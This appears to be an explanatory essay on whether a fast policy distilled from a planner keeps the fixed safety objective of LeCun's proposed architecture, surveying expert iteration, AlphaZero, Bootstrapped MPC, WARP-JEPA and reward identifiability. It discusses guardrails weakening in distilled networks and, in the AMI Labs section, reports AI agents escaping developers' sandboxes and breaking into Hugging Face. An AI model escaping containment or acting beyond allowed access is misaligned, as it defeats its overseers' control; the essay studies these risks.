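# Fast policies trained from planners: can learned values return to the weights of an AI with a fixed objective?

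## The fixed objective, the planner and the fast policy

An artificial agent can choose its actions with a planner or a policy. A planner predicts where several possible courses of action would lead, scores the predicted results against an objective and picks the course that scores best. A policy is a trained neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs an action at once. Planning tends to cope better with situations nobody prepared for, but it takes time and computing power at every decision, whereas a policy needs most of its computation beforehand, in training. Engineers often want both advantages, and a common way to get them is to run the planner many times and train a policy to reproduce its choices.

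This matters for AI safety because some researchers want to put an AI's objective in a component that training never alters, so that the system cannot drift away from what its designers wrote down. Such a fixed objective tightly constrains the planner, which scores every option against it. It constrains the policy less tightly, because the policy's behaviour comes from its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which training sets.

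The best-known design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which he posted on the review site OpenReview while at Meta, describes an agent made of separate, mostly trainable modules around a fixed cost function. He calls it a position paper and claims no priority for the individual ideas. Much of it is a plan for machines that nobody had yet built.

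### The modules

Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world, written s. The world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. LeCun still used this definition in a 2026 lecture, where he described a system that starts from the current state and "an action that you imagine taking" (Brown University, 2026). Each state is a list of numbers rather than a picture, and it leaves out whatever the model cannot predict, such as the exact motion of leaves in the wind. LeCun calls this type of model a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Perception and the world model both learn, mostly by predicting one part of a stream of data from another.

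The cost module reduces a state to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. Lower is better. The number is a sum of two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is the design's fixed objective. Engineers write it, and no learning process may change it. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force on the limbs, dangerous heat and a nearly empty battery, along with social terms that make human pain unpleasant to the machine. Meta AI's plain-language account, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, adds "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints."

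TC is the trainable cost, or critic, a network that estimates how high the intrinsic cost will be later, so the planner doesn't have to look all the way ahead. For example, a robot leaving its charger with a full battery has a low intrinsic cost, but a critic with enough experience can already assign a high number to that state if it leads to a dead battery in a corridor an hour later. A memory module stores past states with the intrinsic costs that followed them, and training reduces the squared difference between TC(s) at one moment and IC(s) some time afterwards. Training changes the critic's weights, but its targets come from the fixed intrinsic cost module.

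Each half of the sum is itself a weighted sum. The intrinsic cost is u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s), with one term for each drive, and the critic has the same form with weights v₁ to vₗ. Another module, the configurator, sets these weights for the task at hand and also adjusts perception, the world model and the actor. VentureBeat gives the example of driving a nail without a hammer. Perception should detect heavy, solid objects, and the cost should reflect whether the object is near enough and easy to wield.

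The word "immutable" therefore applies to the separate terms of the intrinsic cost, but not to their relative weights. LeCun recommends only a simple re-weighting of these terms, because anything more complex could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He puts the flexible goal-setting in the critic instead. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into sub-goals, and calls this the most mysterious part of the proposal.

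The actor outputs the actions. It contains an optimizer, which is a search procedure that needs no training of its own, and a policy module, which is a trained network. These two components give the agent two modes of operation, which LeCun calls Mode-1 and Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 (fast, automatic thought) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thought).

### One decision in each mode

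Mode-2 is the planning mode. A single episode runs as follows.

1. Perception estimates the current state, s[0], and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor produces a first draft of an action sequence, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower the total. Where the world model and the cost are smooth functions, it can compute in which direction a small change to each action would help; otherwise it needs some other search method. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the total is low.
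6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. Then the agent observes the world afresh and the whole process starts again.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, as material for training the critic.

Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control (MPC), and LeCun traces the use of such predictive models in their field to the 1950s. He says that, unlike in the classical version, the agent in his design learns both the world model and the cost function. However, only the critic's half of the cost function can be learned.

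In an invented example, a kitchen robot has to carry a hot pan to the table while a child stands near the direct route. The configurator has set the critic for this task, so each step on which the robot is still carrying the pan adds 1 to the total cost. A guardrail term in the intrinsic cost adds 6 whenever a predicted state has the pan within the child's reach. Over five steps, the direct route has a total cost of 1 + 7 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 9, since the robot arrives early but passes the child on the way. The longer route has a total cost of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the robot takes it. If the child had been in another room, the direct route would have had a total cost of 3, and the robot would have taken that route without any retraining because its predictions would have been different.

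Mode-1 uses almost none of that machinery to choose an action. Perception estimates s[0], the policy module computes a[0] = A(s[0]), and the action goes to the motors. LeCun writes in the caption to his diagram of the episode that a reaction of this kind "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost". In the background, the cost module still scores the state and stores the score in memory, and the world model may predict one step ahead so that it can be corrected when the next observation comes in. Neither result affects the choice of action. If the kitchen robot steers round the child in Mode-1, it does so because its weights map this kind of scene to that kind of movement. The guardrail term still exists, but it has no influence on the step the robot is taking.

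LeCun wants Mode-1 because planning is "onerous". His agent has one world model, which can serve only one demanding task at a time, whereas many specialized policies can run at once. Measurements on a recent system support him on the amount of computation planning requires. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed H-JEPA, a planning system that LeCun and collaborators published in October 2026, and found that the search took between 96.6% and 97.7% of the running time on long tasks. The slowest episodes averaged 92.5 seconds on a high-end Nvidia processor, which is too slow for a robot handling a hot pan. LeCun proposes training the policy on the planner's output, so that a skill the agent first had to work out by planning becomes a quick reaction.

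### Why the cost must not learn

LeCun defends the immutable cost only briefly, despite its importance. He writes that keeping it fixed should prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", and he rules out changes from outside as well as through learning. He doesn't explain the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. If training could alter the cost function as well as the behaviour, the quickest way to a low cost would be to make the function return zero for every state, which would leave the agent with no reason to do anything. More gradually, successive updates could shift the function towards assigning a low cost to whatever the agent already does.

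LeCun also argues more generally for specifying an agent by its objective. Designers could instead program each behaviour by hand, have the agent copy an expert, or have it infer an objective from watching experts. Writing the objective down is simpler than programming behaviours. It is also more robust, because unexpected conditions can make a pre-programmed behaviour useless, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to satisfy it. This is a good argument for Mode-2 but closer to an objection to Mode-1. A policy is not a hand-written rule and may generalise well, but when conditions change, it has no objective at the moment of action with which to find an alternative.

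In later talks, LeCun presented the design as a way to make AI safe. In slides for a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) calls it "Objective-Driven AI" and lists only one job for the actor module, to "find optimal action sequences", which is the planner's job. In a Paris talk from his time at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasted them with large language models, whose developers have to rely on fine-tuning, which is further training after the main round. According to Digital Watch's session summary, *Steering the future of AI*, he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems safe by construction and compares the remaining risk to that of air travel.

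These claims rest on roughly the following reasoning. The agent takes the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and that cost includes the guardrails, so the agent avoids any action it predicts would break them. Designers can steer the agent by changing its goal, without relying on training to instill the right habits.

The argument depends on a world model that predicts well, and a search can do harm by exploiting the model's mistakes. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, Li and colleagues found that H-JEPA's planner reached a far lower predicted cost than their trained network (16.9 against 73.7) but succeeded less often (42% of the time against 48%). They suspect that hard optimization drives the actions into regions where the world model is wrong. Somebody also has to write a good intrinsic cost, and the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that nobody yet knows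 how. Even with a perfect cost and a perfect world model, the argument still assumes that the actions come from the planner, which LeCun's own paper contradicts for part of the agent's life.

### LeCun and AMI Labs in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of the start-up AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. His confidence has not weakened. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him for Fortune in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. In the most prominent one, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, for being "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were "doing exactly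 what they've been asked to do".

LeCun is attributing the problem to poor containment, in a kind of system he does not advocate. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that at a panel in Seoul later that month, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. He gave two reasons: present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful machine will appear overnight. Neither reason concerns where an agent's objective is stored.

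*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a longer conversation in the journal Dædalus, comes closer to the subject. LeCun says people can handle situations they have never faced by planning with a world model, and he contrasts this with networks that give trained answers. Developers can train a language model on the common questions, he says, but there is always a long tail of others, and when one of those comes up, a system that had seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". His criticism is of language models, but it applies just as well to a fast policy, which is also a network that gives trained answers. LeCun and Manyika never discuss the reactive half of LeCun's own design.

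AMI Labs likewise promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". The guardrails apply to the planning, and the company's statement does not mention a fast policy.

The research shows the same preference for planning. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, each predicting farther ahead and in less detail than the one below. The top level searches for a coarse plan whose final predicted state is as close as possible to the goal. Each level's predictions become sub-goals for the level below, and the bottom level searches for the actual movements. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. LeCun is one of the five authors. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) points out that all five list AMI as their affiliation, whereas earlier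 papers by the company's staff mostly listed previous employers.

The same newsletter counts *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) among AMI's output, although the paper comes from Meta and several academic laboratories. The researchers trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. They give a robot a picture of the desired end state, and it searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles the picture.

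Both systems act in Mode-2, so the problem of a policy that bypasses the objective does not arise. They also lack guardrails, because the cost that the planner minimises is a distance between a predicted state and a goal, with no term for pain, heat or a child near the pan. They are research systems for testing whether this kind of planning works at all, so it would be unfair to expect a complete cost module. But they add little to the evidence that was available in 2022 for the claim of safety by design.

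Other groups have started to speed up planning. Li and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, left H-JEPA's world models unchanged and trained networks to propose plans for them, which made episodes on long tasks 9.6 to 18.8 times faster. At the top level, the network proposes 32 plans, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the agent still follows the one with the lowest cost. *LePlanner* (2026) describes another fast controller, for a related world model, that builds a plan and then refines it with the world model's predictions. Neither goes as far as pure Mode-1, but both show how strong the incentive is to move work out of the search and into trained weights. Each further step in that direction would give the cost less influence over what the agent does.

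### Lost skill and changed values

A policy that reproduced the planner's choices faithfully in training can still fail in use, mostly because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. For example, someone who learned to bake at sea level might move to a town high in the mountains and find that their cakes collapse. The recipe and oven are the same, but the batter rises too fast in thin air. A planner with a good model of batter and air pressure could work out a new recipe, whereas a policy would have only the one it learned.

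The baker in this story has lost only some skill. She wants a risen cake as much as she ever did and would call the result a failure. Behaviour can also depart from its original purpose without any loss of skill. A boy grows up in a house where food is short and learns to leave nothing on his plate. Forty years later food is plentiful and his doctor has told him to eat less, but he still finishes the plate, and when he can't, he wraps up the remainder and eats it at midnight. He is good at emptying plates and finds new ways to do it when the usual one fails, but emptying them no longer protects his health as it did when he was a boy.

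His rule fits the working definition of a learned value: a disposition to bring about some outcomes rather than others, which can persist when the objective no longer favours them. In a machine, the disposition would be stored in trained weights. It must steer behaviour towards an outcome, so a fixed reflex doesn't qualify, but it need not involve feelings or awareness.

If the kitchen robot bumps into furniture in an unfamiliar room because its policy lacks skill, practice in more rooms should help. If the policy has instead learned to steer towards something that merely went along with low cost in training, practice may make it better at reaching the wrong thing. A single accident with the pan could look the same from the outside in both cases.

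LeCun's design has several places where a value could be. One is the intrinsic cost, whose terms training cannot change. The critic learns to predict those terms and can get them wrong. The configurator sets how much each term counts, by a method nobody has specified. In Mode-1, the policy's weights determine the action, and the cost plays no part. If the objective cannot change, but training shapes the network that acts, where are the values that guide behaviour?

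## How a planner's choices are trained into a network

A policy network starts with random weights, so nearly all its behaviour comes from training. Engineers can train it on the actions a planner chose, on the predicted cost of actions the network proposes, or on recordings of people or other controllers doing the task. Many methods combine these, and the combination determines how a fixed objective shapes the weights and what else shapes them.

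### LeCun's recipe

LeCun describes the step from Mode-2 to Mode-1 only briefly. The agent plans as usual and arrives at a low-cost sequence of actions, ǎ[0] to ǎ[T], where the mark over the letter distinguishes the finished plan from the first draft. The world model has predicted a state s[t] for each step of the plan. Training then changes the weights of the policy A so as to reduce

D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

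at every step. D is a divergence, meaning some measure of how far the policy's output lies from the planner's. If an action is a list of joint speeds, D could be the squared difference between the two lists. LeCun leaves the choice of D open, although it can decide whether the copy works at all.

In the kitchen example, the planner sent the robot the long way round the child. The training pairs would match each scene along the detour with the movement the robot made there. They would not include the rejected route, the guardrail term or the planner's scores for either route. Given enough scenes, some with a child near the direct route and some without, the network can learn when to turn aside, but only the movements in its training data indicate that a guardrail exists.

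Once trained, the policy can act alone in Mode-1 or supply the first draft of a plan for a new search. To write a draft, the policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the two steps repeat until the plan is complete. The search then starts close to a good answer and should finish sooner. LeCun calls this amortized inference. Amortizing a computation means doing it once, in training, so that each later answer needs only a quick pass through a network, though that answer may be worse. Marino, Piche and colleagues (2021) argue in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that many ordinary policy networks are amortized optimizers, and that mapping states directly to actions can fall short of the best available choice.

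Engineers accept that risk because planning without a trained policy can take a great deal of computing power. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes an attempt to make a four-legged robot push a cube by planning alone, with a large world model. The researchers cut the model's internal steps from four to one and limited the search to one round of refinement per action. Planning in real time still took at least 16 Nvidia H200 processors, so they trained a policy instead.

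### Guided policy search, expert iteration and AlphaZero

LeCun reported no experiments with his recipe, but researchers had been training networks on the output of planners for years. An early method in robotics is guided policy search, which Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) used in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*. A simple optimizer finds good trajectories for a robot, and a policy learns to predict the actions along them from raw observations such as camera images. The optimizer and the policy then take turns, one adjusting its trajectories and the other retraining on them, until both visit the same states.

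The best-known form of this idea comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. In this method, a slow "expert" (a search procedure) trains a fast "apprentice" (a network). Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and supplies a target for the apprentice to imitate.
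3. Training fits a new apprentice to these targets.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches in the next round.

They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game, concentrates on the moves that have been doing well, and picks the move it has tried most often. It ran 10,000 simulations per move.

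What should the apprentice copy? The simplest target is the chosen move, a*. The loss is then −log π(a*|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the apprentice gives to move a in position s. Anthony and colleagues also tried a richer target, the share of simulations that went to each move:

L = −Σₐ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s)

Here n(s,a) is the number of simulations that tried move a, and n(s) is the total number of simulations. Suppose 5,200 simulations went to one move, 4,700 to another and 100 to a blunder. The first loss gives the apprentice no more credit for preferring the second move than for preferring the blunder. The second loss treats the top two moves as almost equally good, so it carries some information about how bad each mistake would be.

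After training on 100,000 positions, both versions failed to predict the expert's move about 47% of the time. Yet the apprentice with the richer target was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games. How often a network picks the same move as its planner is therefore a poor guide to how well it plays. After the apprentice trained on three more batches of positions, drawn from its own play by a procedure called DAgger, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so in this game one pass through the network was about as good as 10,000 simulations.

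DeepMind's AlphaZero uses the same kind of loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained one network with two outputs: move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of how the game will end. Its loss is

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls v towards the actual result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The middle term is the same loss on shares of simulations that was used for Hex, written in different notation, where **π** is the probabilities the search produces. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

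This closely parallels LeCun's design. The rules of chess fix z just as the intrinsic cost fixes the robot's discomfort, v corresponds to the critic, and **p** is the policy. The result of the game trains v directly, but the target for **p** comes from searches that v helps guide. An error in v can therefore pass into the policy even though the rules stay the same. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, but it searched before every move, so its record does not show how well the policy would have played without search.

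### Bootstrapped MPC

A robot's joint speeds vary continuously, so a planner cannot count how often it tried each one. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapted expert iteration to this case in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*. They used the world model from an earlier system, TD-MPC2, whose policy performs much worse than its planner on hard tasks. The model predicts rewards as well as states. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the planner looks for a high total reward. Unlike LeCun's intrinsic cost, the reward function is a trained network, though its training targets come from the environment.

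The planner samples a few hundred or more candidate action sequences, some from the policy and the rest from Gaussian distributions (bell curves).

The world model predicts where each action sequence leads. A sequence's score is the sum of its predicted rewards plus a value network's estimate of the rewards after the last predicted step. The planner moves its Gaussians towards the best-scoring sequences and repeats the process. It ends with a distribution, π, that has a mean and a spread for each component of the next action, and draws the action from it.

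The policy also outputs a Gaussian, p, and training pulls it towards the planner's:

L = Σₜ λᵗ [KL(πₜ ‖ pₜ) / max(1, S) − β H(pₜ)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The factor λᵗ gives less weight to later steps. S tracks how widely the divergence has been varying and keeps the loss on a similar scale across tasks. The entropy term, H, slightly rewards the policy for keeping its distribution broad.

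When both distributions have the same spread σ, the divergence for one component of the action is (difference in means)² / (2σ²). If the means differ by 0.2, the divergence is 2 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.125 when σ is 0.4. The policy therefore has to follow the planner more closely where the planner settled on a narrow range of actions than where many actions scored about equally well.

The whole algorithm runs as follows.

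1. Plan in each state, draw an action from π and carry it out. Store the state, action, reward, next state and π in a buffer.
2. Take a batch of 256 samples from the buffer and update the world model.
3. Update the value network. Its target is the predicted reward for the policy's action plus the discounted value of the predicted next state.
4. Update the policy with the loss above, using the stored π as the target.
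5. At every tenth update, plan again for 20 of the samples with the latest networks, and overwrite their old targets.

Wang and colleagues call the fifth step "lazy reanalyze". Stored targets go out of date because the planner improves as its networks do. Earlier methods re-planned 99% or more of the samples at every update and then discarded the results. Lazy reanalyze re-plans 20 samples in every 2,560, or 0.8%, and keeps the results, which adds only 10 to 20% to the training time. Re-planning less often made the results worse, and re-planning more often improved them little.

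As a result, the policy learns partly from choices the current planner would no longer make. The buffer holds up to a million steps, many with targets from an earlier world model and value network. An agent of the kind LeCun proposes would have the same problem if trained this way. Its intrinsic cost would stay fixed, but its policy would still learn from plans chosen using an older, less accurate critic.

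Even so, the policy acting alone performed nearly as well as the planner across 28 simulated control tasks, and Wang and colleagues suggest using it without planning where speed matters. On the seven hardest tasks, the full system needed about 90,000 steps of experience to reach a high score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. But the policy was tested on the same tasks it was trained on, so these results are little evidence of what it would do in conditions for which the planner had never supplied a target.

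Imitation can also be selective. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, train a network to suggest sub-goals to a planner. The network learns first from human or other demonstrations, and later from states the planner reached and sub-goals it achieved. This keeps plans that scored well in planning but failed in practice out of the training data, a check that LeCun's recipe lacks.

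### Training on the cost itself

A network can also learn from the objective without copying a planner. The network outputs an action, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores it. Because each stage is a smooth function, training can work backwards from the score to compute how each of the network's weights should change to lower the score.

Suppose a robot stands at position 2 and its goal is at 5. The world model predicts that the new position equals the old one plus the action, and the cost is the squared distance to the goal. The network outputs a move of 1, which gives a predicted position of 3 and a cost of 4. The slope of the cost with respect to the action is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so a larger move would lower the cost, and training adjusts the weights to make the move larger. Repeated updates bring the move towards 3 without anyone supplying 3 as the correct answer.

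The calculation needs a world model because, as LeCun notes, gradients cannot pass through the real world. The model also has to stay frozen during this training, or the system could lower its cost by learning to predict good outcomes instead of bringing them about.

The Dreamer series of agents trains its policies on similar imagined experience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes Dreamer from MPC by when the computing happens, which is during training for Dreamer and at decision time for MPC. It adds that the behaviour Dreamer learns depends strongly on the quality of the world model. *LePlanner* also trains its controller through a frozen world model, and never uses recorded actions as targets.

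One recent system allows a rough comparison with imitation. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a network called RP1 to improve plans. In each round, RP1 receives the current plan, a critic's score for the predicted outcome and the gradient of that score, and returns a revised plan. It never sees the state or the goal directly, so it has to learn how to revise plans and cannot simply memorize which action suits each scene. They compared it with L2O-MPC, which learns to revise plans by imitating a planner given more computation.

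On short trips through a simulated pair of rooms, RP1 and L2O-MPC both succeeded at least 98% of the time. On longer trips, RP1 succeeded 99.3% of the time with one world model, compared with 92.7% for L2O-MPC, and 94.0% with another, compared with 46.7%. RP1 also used 9 simulated rollouts per decision, while L2O-MPC used 256. We can't attribute the whole gap to imitation, because the systems differ in other ways and this is a single navigation task. But the results do show that a network can learn to plan well from a cost alone.

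### WARP-JEPA: the cost plus recorded behaviour

WARP-JEPA, the system Li and colleagues built to speed up H-JEPA, combines the cost's gradient with imitation of recorded behaviour. Its networks propose 32 plans at the top level and 16 at each level below, for the frozen world model to score, and they learn from a loss with two parts:

L = L_cost + λ L_clone

L_cost is 95% the predicted cost of the lowest-cost proposal and 5% the average predicted cost of all the proposals. L_clone is the squared distance between the recorded actions and the nearest proposal. Training a network to copy recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. The weight on L_clone, λ, is 0.05 at the top level and 1 below. Only the lowest-cost and nearest proposals affect the loss much, so the others can vary.

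Episodes on a short task ran only about 3 times faster than with search, a much smaller gain than on long tasks. The system still runs a short gradient search at the ends of episodes, and removing it would increase the speed gain. Success rates rose by up to 33.3 percentage points, with the largest increase in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The method cannot repair a bad world model. With a four-level model of Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block, no planner succeeded more than 1.2% of the time.

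A smaller experiment on Push-T with a two-level model separates the effects of the cost and the recordings.

| Source of the top-level plan | Predicted cost | Difference from recorded actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 215.0 | 0 | not run |
| Online search | 16.9 | 4.23 | 42.0% |
| Best of 32 proposals, with cloning | 73.7 | 1.25 | 48.0% |
| Best of 32 proposals, without cloning | 74.7 | 3.14 | 42.7% |
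| Average of the 32 proposals | 314.8 | 0.97 | 28.0% |

The 6-point gap between online search and the proposals trained with cloning is too small to be statistically significant on 150 tasks. But in the main experiments, which used three separately trained models and 750 attempts, the best version of WARP-JEPA won clearly, by 64.7% to 40.8%.

The top row helps explain why online search gained so little from its low predicted cost. In training, the goals are later moments from the same recordings, so the recorded actions should end almost exactly at the goal. If the test segments are built the same way, most of the 215 must come from errors in the world model. In that case, a search that lowers the predicted cost to 16.9 has found plans that score much better in the model than plans that work in reality.

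The cloning term barely changed the predicted cost of the best proposals, but it brought their actions much closer to the recorded ones. Where the cost rated many plans about equally, the recordings determined which of them the network would favour. That may be helpful if the recordings keep the agent to movements the world model can predict. It also lets the people or controllers who made the recordings influence the agent's behaviour independently of the cost. If they always carried pans round the left side of the table, the network could learn to prefer the left even though no term in the objective calls for it.

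*LeFlow* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a network learns offline to generate whole paths to a goal and the frozen world model then checks them. Both systems still use the objective in each decision, but only to choose among the plans already generated.

### When the average of two good plans is a bad one

The worst row in the table, the average of the 32 proposals, shows a failure that can ruin an otherwise faithful copy. Suppose a robot faces a pillar, and the planner steered 30 degrees left in half the training examples and 30 degrees right in the other half. Under squared error, a policy that always goes left has an average loss of (0² + 60²)/2 = 1,800, while one that goes straight ahead has an average loss of 30² = 900. Training therefore pushes the policy toward going straight, into the pillar. *RoCUS* (2020), a work on understanding robot controllers, warns that squared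 error would lead to "a head-on collision" for a network trained on a motion planner's paths.

Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, measured the loss in performance on a seven-jointed robot arm, which can reach the same position in many ways. Their planner could settle on different ones depending on where its search began. In simulation, the planner succeeded in 93.2% of trials, while a network trained on its solutions with squared error succeeded in 10.3%. They also trained a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one of the possible answers, and it succeeded in 95.8%. On the real arm, the planner succeeded in 87.8% of trials, the squared-error network in 12.9% and the diffusion model in 93.0%.

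The diffusion model could outperform the planner partly because the researchers had removed the planner's unsatisfactory solutions, about 5% of the data, before training. It was also faster, issuing control commands 250 times a second on the real arm, compared with the planner's 10. But a network that can represent both left and right may switch between them from one moment to the next, making the arm jerk. The team could use the model on hardware only after adding a term that held it to its previous direction.

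The arm also had to avoid a spherical obstacle, which the networks did less reliably than the planner. In simulation, the planner never cut into the sphere by more than 1% of its radius. The diffusion model stayed within that limit in 88.5% of runs and the squared-error network in 80.3%. The planner enforced avoidance as a constraint on every plan, while the networks only learned it from examples. Generating 100 plans and picking one that passed a collision check raised the diffusion model's figure to 95.1%. A guardrail may also become less reliable when a planner is distilled into a network, even if the network does better than the planner at the task itself.

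Hex and chess largely avoid the averaging problem because their moves are separate options. A network can give 50% to each of two moves and then play one. Bootstrapped MPC is more prone to the problem because its policy has a single bell curve. If the planner goes left on one occasion and right on another in nearly the same state, the best-fitting curve is a broad one centred on the pillar. WARP-JEPA can avoid this by generating many proposals, provided that something selects one of them. Averaging the proposals instead of selecting one cut success from 48% to 28%, even though the averaged plan was closer to the recorded actions.

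Another solution is to have the network choose only between left and right. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), the full planner tries both sides of every relevant obstacle, so with N obstacles it solves 2ᴺ optimization problems at each step. A network learns which combination of sides scored best. An optimizer that still applies the safety constraints then computes the movement. The network never issues the command itself, though a wrong prediction may waste time or make the optimization problem harder to solve.

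A network that steers into a pillar because of averaging has lost skill in the sense used earlier. It has no preference for hitting the pillar, and a better loss function or a different output format fixes the problem. The other possibility is that a policy picks up preferences of its own from the sources of its training data. The table sorts the methods by what each lets into the weights of the policy or proposal network.

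| Method | Planner's outputs | Cost gradients | Demonstrators' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: Mode-2 to Mode-1 | The best action at each step | None | None |
| Levine and colleagues: guided policy search | Actions along optimized trajectories | None | None |
| Anthony and colleagues: expert iteration | The chosen move, or each move's share of the search | None | None |
| Silver and colleagues: AlphaZero's move probabilities | Each move's share of the search | None | None |
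| Wang and colleagues: Bootstrapped MPC | A distribution over actions, sometimes out of date | None | None |
| Marquez Julbe and colleagues: diffusion model | Solutions that reached the target | None | None |
| He and colleagues: sub-goal suggestions | Sub-goals the planner reached | None | Sub-goals from demonstrations |
| *LePlanner* | None | Predicted distance to the goal | A penalty on unusual actions |
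| Sommer and Schilling: RP1 | None | A learned critic's estimate of the remaining cost | Limits on the size of actions |
| Li and colleagues: WARP-JEPA | None | Predicted distance to the goal | Recorded actions, through the cloning term |

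## What the distilled weights store

In six of those ten methods, the network learns only from the planner's outputs. The planner must combine several things to produce each output, but the output is just an action or, at most, a probability for each action.

### One choice, several possible reasons

A common kind of planner searches H steps ahead and uses a critic to score the last predicted state. It picks the actions a[0] to a[H−1] that minimise

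IC(s[1]) + … + IC(s[H]) + TC(s[H]), where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The planner's action depends on the current state s[0], the intrinsic cost IC, the critic TC, the world model Pred and the horizon H. Changing any one of them can change the action, but changes in two of them can cancel out.

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach the far end of a building. The left corridor takes 3 steps and the right one takes 5. Each step adds a penalty of 1, and disturbing a person adds 20. If someone is standing in the left corridor, the total penalty is 3 + 20 = 23 for going left and 5 for going right, so the planner sends the robot right. If the person is in the right corridor, the totals are 3 for left and 25 for right, so the planner sends it left.

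A second robot's objective has no term for people. Its world model predicts that anyone standing in a corridor will hold it up for 20 steps, so its totals are also 23 and 5, or 3 and 25. It makes the same choices as the first robot, but only because its world model predicts that people will delay it. If both world models learned that people step aside immediately, only the second robot would start brushing past them.

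The horizon and the critic can also produce the same choice. Both corridors cost 2 over the first 2 steps, so a planner that looks only that far ahead chooses by the critic's estimate of the remaining cost. With a person on the left, the correct estimates are 21 for the left corridor and 3 for the right. But a critic that took no account of people would also send the robot right if it estimated 4 for the left corridor because badly lit places had led to collisions before.

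In all these cases the training example is the same, a view of the two corridors with a person on the left, paired with the action "right". A loss that compares actions can't distinguish the planners or recover the size of the penalty. With a person on the left, the planner goes right whenever 3 plus the penalty is more than 5, so any penalty above 2 gives the same choices in both scenes.

Richer training targets preserve more information about the planner's costs. Suppose the planner supplied a probability for each corridor, with odds of exp(0.1 × the difference in cost) in favour of the lower-cost one. With a person on the left and a penalty of 20, the difference is 18 and the right corridor gets 86%. With a penalty of 3, the difference is 1 and it gets 52%. A network trained on these probabilities would store some information about how large the cost difference was. It still couldn't distinguish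 the robot that avoids disturbing people from the one that expects a 20-step delay, because their costs are identical.

### Many objectives fit the same choices

Researchers have also studied this ambiguity by trying to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to recover a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions usually makes the same behaviour optimal, and they suggested choosing the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

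Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how large the set is, assuming unlimited data. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding 10 points to the robot's reward at the middle of either corridor and subtracting them at the far door leaves every route's total unchanged (ignoring any discount for later rewards), so the best route in any building also stays the same.

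The ambiguity matters more in states that the optimal policy never visits. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those states is almost unconstrained, except that it must not make them worth a detour. The corridor planner never disturbs anyone, so its choices show only that the penalty is above 2.

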